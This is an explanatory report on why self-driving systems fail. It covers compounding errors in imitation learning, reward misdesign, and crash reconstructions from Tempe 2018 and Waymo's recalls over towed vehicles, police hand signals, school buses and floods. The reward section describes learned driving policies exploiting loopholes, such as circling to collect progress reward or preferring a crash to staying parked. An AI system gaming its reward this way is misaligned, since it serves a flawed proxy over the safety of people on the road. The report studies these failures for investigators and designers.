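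Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the chance of a wrong decision in situations that the expert would meet. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the learner's total cost J(π) and the expert's total cost J(π*) satisfy

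J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra penalty is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, it would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The square appears because an early mistake can make every later step wrong too. A mistake at the first step can make all 100 steps wrong, a mistake at the second can make 99 wrong, and so on. Adding these up gives 5,050, and multiplying by 0.001 gives about 5. The bound rounds this up to 10, but it grows at the same rate, so a drive twice as long can have four times as many wrong steps. This is only a worst-case limit. Many slips in driving are harmless because the next decision corrects them.

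Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to supply the missing corrections. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the expert's driving.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action the expert would have taken.
4. Add the labelled situations to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

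The bound then becomes linear in the number of steps:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With u = 1, the same error rate over 100 steps gives 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant that does not grow with T, and it requires enough rounds of training.

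The improvement depends on u. A driver can correct a slight drift within a second or two, so u is small. If the car pulls out in front of a lorry, u is much larger, because even an expert may not be able to prevent the crash. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. Corrective data therefore helps least with mistakes that nobody can undo.

The 2010 tests used a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where the learner could safely make mistakes. On a public road, somebody would have to let a half-trained network drive into dangerous situations so that an expert could label the result. Developers can do this in simulation, where they also distinguish open-loop from closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the model's planned trajectory with a recording, so the model's errors never change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and its errors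 affect what it sees later.

In late 2025, *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* reported that end-to-end systems with good open-loop results still often do much worse in closed loop. The paper attributes this to causal confusion. That explanation is compatible with compounding, since a misleading cue can cause the first error and the unfamiliar situation that follows can cause more. The paper's method reduced the problem by taking part of the training signal from what the system perceives and relying less on the expert's path. Its model did much better than earlier methods on Bench2Drive, a demanding closed-loop benchmark, but still passed only 48.64 per cent of the tests.

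### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems because the car learns from the results of its own actions. But somebody has to write a reward function, which defines how good each result is. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and proposes eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward function is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning that it may be.

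| Check | Question for the designer | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a style of driving instead of an outcome? | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| Preference order | Does it rank two drives as people would? | A crash halfway scores above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes would it accept for the sake of completed trips? | One collision per kilometre |
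| Loopholes | Does a bad habit of the trained car earn reward? | Driving in circles to collect reward for progress |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out something people care about? | Without a term for comfort, the car accelerates harshly |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count one outcome twice? | Separate penalties for a collision and for repairs |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the car behaved well? | All eight teams that described their process had done so |
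| Incomplete description | Can outsiders reconstruct the whole task? | Only one of the ten papers made this possible |

The reward published with the CARLA simulator fails the second check. At each step it is

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

where Δd is progress in metres, Δv is the change in speed in kilometres per hour, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms cover how much of the car has moved onto the pavement or into the other lane. Knox and colleagues assume a route of one kilometre and a car that leaves its lane and crashes halfway at 60 kilometres per hour. It earns 500 for progress and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for total damage, which comes to 501. A car that stays parked earns 0. Under this reward, maximum damage costs as much as a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

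A completed trip earns a reward of 1,003, so a car that can drive safely still does best by arriving. The flaw matters when the car can't drive safely, because setting off and crashing earns more than staying put. Seven of the nine rewards that the team could test this way had the same flaw.

The other two fail the check on risk. One gives a car at an intersection about 0.8 in total for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. If p is the chance of success, crossing and waiting are equally good when

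0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. A car that crashed in one crossing out of seven would score better than a car that waited. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine was for a racing game, where a real-world standard hardly applies.

One possible defense of these rewards is that a heavy crash penalty can teach a car early in its training not to move at all. Knox's team accept that this can happen. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves, while keeping a separate record of what the designers really want.

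These were research projects, and the companies that run robotaxis do not publish their rewards. Some current planners learn from an explicit list of goals. GTRS, for example, predicts separate scores for collisions, staying on the drivable area, traffic lights and progress, among others. When Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three of its internal features, its overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, while its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The real gain is smaller, because their analysis tool had already lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496. The planner had been choosing risky trajectories for the sake of progress. The overall score improved when it stopped, so the published weights did not require those risks. The fault lay in what the network had learned about the goals, which reading the reward function would not have revealed.

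### Rare events and the limits of more data

Training usually minimises an average error, and rare events hardly affect an average. Suppose one scene in 10,000 shows something unusual, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, and a network gets all of these scenes wrong, along with 2 per cent of ordinary ones. Correcting every unusual scene would lower the average error by 0.01 percentage points. Cutting the error on ordinary scenes from 2 per cent to 1.98 per cent would lower it by twice as much. Ten times as many recordings would contain ten times as many unusual scenes, but their proportion, and therefore their effect on the average, would stay the same.

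More data can even make a car drive worse. In most of the 2019 tests by Codevilla and colleagues, networks trained on 10 hours of driving did better than networks trained on 100. The additional hours repeated common behaviours faster than they added new ones. The networks also reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the data. These results show that hours driven are a poor measure of what a network has had the chance to learn. However, all the training data came from one small simulated town, so the results do not show that a company with cars in many cities would get worse results by collecting more.

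Errors can also compound in situations that are rare in the training data. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a vehicle that avoided obstacles poorly because its training data contained mostly open space. When it made an error near an obstacle, the error could grow because the network had not learned how to recover.

Developers can give difficult scenes more weight in training, as Motional did with DriveIRL, but this cannot help with events missing from the data. They can also stage events on a test track or generate them in simulation. Staged scenes cover only what somebody thought to stage, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the gap between simulated and real driving as an unsolved problem. Extensive driving has not eliminated rare failures either. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver,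 and some still entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. The company has not published enough to show whether a lack of training examples was the cause.

Collecting examples of one rare event can also create a new shortcut. Suppose a company adds 10,000 recordings of closed lanes, and nearly all of them include a trailer with a flashing arrow. The network may learn to avoid the trailer but still drive into a lane closed off only by a row of cones. To check for this, testers need scenes of closed lanes without a trailer and of open lanes with a trailer parked beside them.

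## Reconstructing a decision from the records: objects misread or forgotten

The data a car records while driving can show whether the software missed an object, predicted its movement wrongly or had learned to respond to the wrong cue, which video of a crash seldom shows. An investigator can read the data in the order the software produced them, from the sensors to the final manoeuvre.

### Six questions and the records that answer them

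| Question | Records that answer it | What outsiders usually have |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sensors record? | Raw camera, lidar and radar data | Bystander or dashcam video, if anyone filmed |
| How did the system classify the object? | The list of detected objects, with each change of type, position and speed | Nothing, unless a public investigator publishes it |
| What did the system predict the object would do? | The predicted paths at each moment | Sometimes a phrase in a recall filing |
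| Which options did the car have? | The candidate trajectories, including those a safety filter removed | Nothing |
| What made it choose one of them? | Scores, software version, actions of the safety layer, messages from remote staff | The company's summary |
| What change would have altered the choice? | Replays of the recorded scene with one thing changed | The company's account of its own simulations |

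The order matters because an early mistake affects the later steps. If the object list contains no pedestrian, an investigator cannot tell from the planner's scores how heavily it weighs a collision with a person. The first fault may not be the only one, because a car that classifies a pedestrian late can still stop in time if it then brakes hard immediately.

The state of the automated system at impact can mislead an investigator about who was driving. In the Uber crash described below, the safety driver took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the system off. It had been driving for the previous 19 minutes.

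Companies hold nearly all of these records. In the United States they must report certain crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, but the public copies are short and leave out details. NHTSA can demand more information once it opens an investigation. Outsiders sometimes prompt an investigation. NHTSA, for example, began examining how Waymo's cars behave near school buses after a media report of a single incident.

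A pure end-to-end model may leave no record of the steps between the sensor data and the manoeuvre, so an investigator has to work from the sensor data and replays of the scene.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The fullest public reconstruction of a self-driving car's decision concerns the death of Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about ten in the evening when a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit her. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). Uber had designed the system to do all the driving on mapped routes, but a safety driver had to supervise it during testing.

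The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the data moment by moment, and the table below condenses that record. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 kilometres per hour).

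| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What happened in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | Lidar detects her; the software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | The type changes and the software drops her tracking history |
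| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | The type stays the same, so the software can use her history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | The software drops her history at each switch |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The software drops her history again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The type stays the same |
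| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software drops her history and plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering round her is no longer possible; a one-second delay before braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | The delay ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
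| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car's radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip. The dashcam video understates how well a person could have seen her. She appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look unavoidable. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards the site under the same lighting and could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres).

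The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and the way the software predicted movement made this error worse than a wrong label usually is. It combined an object's earlier positions with a goal typical of that type of object. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It then had only one position, which isn't enough to work out a speed or direction.

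The goals that the software assigned to objects also led to wrong predictions. The software assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so they counted as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's way. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, which none of these rules predicted. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, each prediction placed her outside the car's path, so the planner had no predicted collision to brake for.

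Classifying her correctly might not have been enough for the software to predict that she would cross the road. The software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

When the car finally registered an emergency, its options were narrow by design. Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The second figure is a jerk limit, which stops the braking force from building up too abruptly. In an emergency, the software followed these steps:

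1. It held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the safety driver.
2. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The car would therefore have braked hard in a slightly less serious emergency, but in this one it slowed gently. It is unclear whether it began to slow before the safety driver took the wheel.

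Before the slowdown plan existed, the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 miles per hour because it was approaching a planned right turn. The software had made the plan to slow for the turn 3.6 seconds before the impact. A reader of the speed column could mistake this slowing for a response to Herzberg.

Uber supplied the evidence about its software's classifications and predictions. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, investigators built the timeline from a data summary from the company and a playback of the sensor data. They could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders in the car, and the two sources agreed. Volvo's recorders held no data on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

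### What would have changed the outcome

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and under the jerk limit, braking would have taken more than a second to reach its permitted maximum. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 miles per hour instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 miles per hour, a speed at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. To avoid hitting her at all, the software needed to predict her path earlier.

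Uber later ran the recorded scene through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. By then Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history when its type changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and had removed a delay before braking. The NTSB's factual report says this version contained other changes too. The replay supports the claim that the new software would have avoided this crash, but it cannot show which change was responsible. To find out, Uber would have had to rerun the scene with each change alone and then in combination.

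Volvo simulated a different change, leaving on its cars' built-in emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. Across 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British research body, produced better evidence on a test track, where the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

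Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching off Volvo's braking. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which command should take priority, so Volvo's braking could stay on.

### The supervision that failed

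Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies that its software could not handle. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The camera facing her showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She last looked down six seconds before the impact, for about five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no activity. Records from a streaming company showed that her account was playing a television programme for the whole trip.

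An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time. The safety driver's inattention explains why nobody corrected the software's decision, but not why the software made it.

The NTSB also blamed the way Uber ran its tests. It listed poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. It attributed these problems to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the safety drivers. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

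The company expected some pedestrians to cross between junctions. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its training prepared safety drivers for people who cross away from a crosswalk. But the software had no rule for predicting such a crossing. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

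### Phantom braking

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 100,000 kilometres, and its software raises a false alarm once every 1,000 kilometres. There would be 100 false alarms for every real emergency. If the car braked for every alarm, about 99 per cent of its emergency stops would be phantom braking. A one-second check might prevent most of these false stops, but at 72 kilometres per hour the car would travel 20 metres during the check.

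Needless braking is dangerous as well as unpleasant, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode before Herzberg's death. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count does not show how often the test car had braked unnecessarily.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour and had also changed other parts of the software, so its report does not show that a car could operate without the delay at 45 miles per hour.

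The six questions also apply to phantom braking. Comparing the object list with the raw sensor data shows whether the system misread the scene, and the predicted paths show whether it wrongly expected a neighbouring car to swerve. If the object list and predicted paths are both correct, a rule about following distance or a badly chosen weight may have caused the braking. A driver's complaint is not enough to tell these causes apart, and Motional's safety driver blamed a cone that turned out not to be the cause.

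### The investigations of Tesla

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE22002) into phantom braking in about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking with driver assistance switched on. Tesla had begun leaving radar out of these models in 2021. The lack of radar was an obvious possible cause, but the timing alone does not establish that it caused the braking.

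Two later NHTSA investigations concern Full Self-Driving in cars whose drivers had to supervise it. The agency opened PE24031 in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later, the agency opened PE25012 after reports that cars had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. In 2025 it also asked Tesla for information about its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, which began service with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat.

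The notices that open these cases contain allegations and do not establish a cause. NHTSA can expand a case, close it or press for a recall. Its online files list the current status of each case by case number.

Before its Tempe report, the NTSB had examined two crashes of Teslas using driver assistance, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. In both, it found that the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. A crash can involve both an inattentive driver and a software fault, as the one in Tempe did.

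### The towed pickup

Waymo's first recall followed two collisions with the same vehicle. On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck drove along the centre turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

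Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, states that the software may have wrongly predicted the movement of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) also attributes the error to the lasting mismatch between the directions the two vehicles pointed. Neither document describes a failure to detect the towed pickup.

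Waymo has not published the path its software predicted for the pickup, and on the recall form it entered "NR" ("not reported") for the cause of the defect. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction its body or its turned wheels pointed, and so leave the lane. That would explain why the cars kept going, but it is an inference.

Because both cars made the same mistake in the same unusual scene, the second collision points to a systematic fault in the software they shared. A momentary sensor error could explain one crash, but it is unlikely to happen again minutes later when another car encounters the same pickup. Human drivers also misjudge strange vehicles, but one driver's mistake is much weaker evidence of what the next driver will do.

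Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024, before it filed the recall in February. The filing describes the remedy only as a new software release, so an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo changed how the software handles badly towed pickups or corrected a broader assumption about how vehicles move. The broader fix might also help with a trailer that swings out of its lane or a car sliding sideways on ice.

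### The officer's hand signal

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes (26E086) and one over junctions where a police officer or another person directs traffic by hand (26E087). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each appears to cover the company's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that an officer directing traffic replaces the normal rules of the road with temporary ones.

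The recall follows a crash on 8 May 2026. According to the summary of Waymo's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA probably describes the same event. The public version, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), places the crash in Austin in May 2026 but hides the day and street names, so the match is not certain. According to the report, officers were directing traffic, and the Waymo car stopped, then entered the junction after cross traffic had cleared. It collided with another car that an officer had directed into the junction. The Waymo car was travelling at 8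 miles per hour with nobody supervising from the driver's seat, and both vehicles had to be towed.

The crash report does not mention that an officer had told the Waymo car to stop, or that the car had lost sight of the officer. Someone reading only this report would probably conclude that the car had misjudged a gap in the traffic. The report also lists the location and conditions as within the system's operational design domain, so Waymo cannot treat the junction as somewhere the car was never meant to drive.

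Together, the two accounts answer only some of the six questions. The car responded to the officer's first signal, so the system had apparently detected and interpreted it. Neither account gives the software's prediction for the other car or its score for continuing to wait. AutoSpies comments that the car apparently forgot the instruction once the officer was out of sight. That would resemble what happened in Tempe, where the software discarded what it had recorded about Herzberg whenever her classification changed. The software may instead have kept the instruction but given more weight to the apparently clear junction.

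Waymo could test these explanations by replaying the scene with the officer always in view and everything else unchanged. If the car still moves off, it can make the mistake without losing sight of the officer, and the software may be giving the signal too little weight. If the car waits, the mistake depended on the blocked view. Engineers could then vary how long the officer is hidden to find out whether the software drops the instruction immediately or after a few seconds.

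Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, according to AutoSpies. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company completed it on 6 November. Neither account specifies how long an updated car will follow an officer's instruction once it can no longer detect the officer. The car may repeat the crash if the instruction lapses too soon, but it could go on blocking the junction after the officer has left if the instruction never lapses.

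## Finding a conflict between goals: school buses and flooded roads

A self-driving car can detect a hazard, keep track of it and still make the wrong choice because its planner gives more weight to another goal. From outside, the car often seems to hesitate, slowing or stopping for the hazard and then driving on while it is still there. Slowing does not prove that the car responded to the hazard, since Uber's car in Tempe slowed because it was approaching a planned turn.

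An investigator who suspects a conflict between goals should first check that the object list contained the hazard, correctly classified, until the car moved off, and that the planner evaluated waiting but scored it lower than driving on. The investigator can then replay the scene without whatever triggered the competing goal, and if the car now waits, the conflict caused the original choice to drive on.

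NHTSA asked Waymo for some of this evidence in December 2025, while investigating how the company's cars behave near school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. It also asked Waymo to explain each decision that led to a possible traffic violation.

### The school bus recall

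American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Texas law, for example, requires approaching drivers to stop and wait until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses whose signals were on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, includes Waymo's explanation of why cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on before the bus's signals ended. Waymo had designed the system to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While yielding to a school bus, the system could calculate that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and it then "reasoned that it should proceed" to get out of the way. Waymo does not give the scores behind this choice.

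Getting out of a school bus's way makes sense when the bus is trying to pull out, but not while children are boarding. Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the bus will not leave until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals.

### How a new release exposed an old ranking

The goal of not impeding priority vehicles was already in the software, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the system sometimes concluded that the car was in the way.

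In an invented example, waiting earns 5 points for obeying the bus's signals and loses 8 points multiplied by the estimated probability that the car is in the way. Driving on scores 0. The old software estimates the probability at 10 per cent, so waiting scores 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, and the car waits. The new software estimates it at 70 per cent, so waiting scores 5 − 5.6 = −0.6, and the car drives past the bus.

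Nobody has changed the weights in this example. The ranking was wrong from the start, because any estimate above 62.5 per cent would make the car leave. The problem stayed hidden because the old software never produced an estimate that high. Engineers who checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate on average could have missed it. To find it, they would have had to run the whole system through scenes with stopped school buses.

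Engineers could fix the fault by correcting the prediction, but the bad ranking of goals would remain, and a later release might expose it again. Waymo says it changed the ranking so that getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This fix is more durable, but it works only when the system recognises the signals.

The recall also shows why past mileage is limited evidence about new software. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, the month before the software release, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that if the failures were new, safety on earlier miles did not predict how the changed software would behave around school buses.

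### From the first event to the update

The new release was in wide use by mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first such event it knew of.

On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove round the front of it. The car passed close to children who were getting off, then continued along the other side past the bus's stop arm. A media report of this event led NHTSA to open investigation PE25013 on 17 October. The two descriptions differ on whether the car stopped or only slowed, so they may not refer to the same event.

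In October Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such violations and traced it to the conflict between goals. On 30 October the company decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

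Waymo's explanation may not cover every violation. It describes cars that yield and then set off again, but Koopman objects that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. A car that never slows may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals. In December, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May. The August release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

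### Violations after the update

Waymo, the school districts and NHTSA count different things, so their figures cannot simply be added or subtracted. Austin's figures come mainly from cameras on the district's 519 buses, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The November 2025 figure comes from *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the director of NHTSA's defects office. The later Atlanta figure comes from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

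| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it attributes to the recalled behaviour | 12, up to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | Waymo cars illegally passing its buses | 19 by late November 2025; 24 by mid-January 2026 |
| Atlanta schools | Waymo cars illegally passing their buses since May 2025 | 6 by December 2025; 9 by late January 2026 |
| NHTSA | Incidents it identified in its first investigation | Total confidential; most after 17 November 2025 |

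Five of Austin's first 19 cases came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. These five are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The later cases are stronger evidence. In December, Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven school buses in a district parking lot, and the district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed.

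On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its earlier investigation. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, "a majority" of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The agency's public summary lists eight Austin citations, but the agency is keeping the total and the number reported by Waymo confidential.

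NHTSA's statement that the "majority" of cases came after the update is hard to reconcile with the Austin figures. Fourteen of the district's first 19 cases apparently came before 5 November. If NHTSA counted all 14, it must have found at least 15 after the update, but Austin had recorded no more than ten by mid-January. NHTSA may have other reports, perhaps from Waymo or other cities, or it may have left out some of the early Austin cases.

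The update could have reduced violations even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update lasted up to a year. If violations fell from ten a month to two, there would be 20 in the first two months and 24 in the next twelve, so most would still come after the update. That would be an improvement, but it would not mean Waymo had fixed the problem.

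Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, especially where buses have no cameras. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

The later violations may also have a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car drove past a bus in Austin after a remote assistance worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Changing how the planner ranks its goals would not prevent that mistake. According to Koopman, Waymo also told an Austin television station that it had worked with the district to collect data on light patterns. This suggests the company was looking at how its cars recognise the signals as well as how they rank their goals. NHTSA's query is meant to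 find out what caused the incidents after the update.

### Slowing for a flood without stopping

Waymo's cars also had a fault in which they could detect floodwater and keep driving. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo says that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. Driving into floodwater can make a car lose control.

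On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mile per hour (64 kilometre per hour) speed limit. It detected the water and continued at a reduced speed. The recall report does not give the location, but Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* places the event in San Antonio, Texas.

Waymo does not explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. Its planner may have given more weight to the danger of stopping on those roads, since a driver behind might not react in time. Suppose the planner assigns stopping a penalty of 15 points on a fast road and 3 on a quiet street. The penalty for entering the water slowly is 1 point for the delay, plus 50 points times the probability that the water is too deep. If the system estimates that probability at 20 per cent, the penalty for entering is 1 + 10 = 11 points. The car would stop on the quiet street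 but drive into the same water on the fast road, where it would stop only if its estimate rose above 28 per cent.

These numbers are invented. The system may have weighted its goals badly, or it may have underestimated the water's depth. An investigator would need the system's estimate of whether the water was passable to tell which happened.

Waymo responded on the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a permanent remedy was still under development on 11 May. The restrictions reduce the chance that a car will meet floodwater, but they do not change how it responds, so a burst water main on a dry day could still expose the fault.

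### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo defends its record partly by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. The company also claimed that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

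Human drivers also break this rule. Austin's school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 are a small share of that, but the company also has a small share of the city's cars. Koopman estimates that it had about 200 there, which gives 12 violations per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. His comparison is rough, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. If each robotaxi met twelve times as many stopped buses as a private car, the two would have about the same rate of violations per stopped bus.

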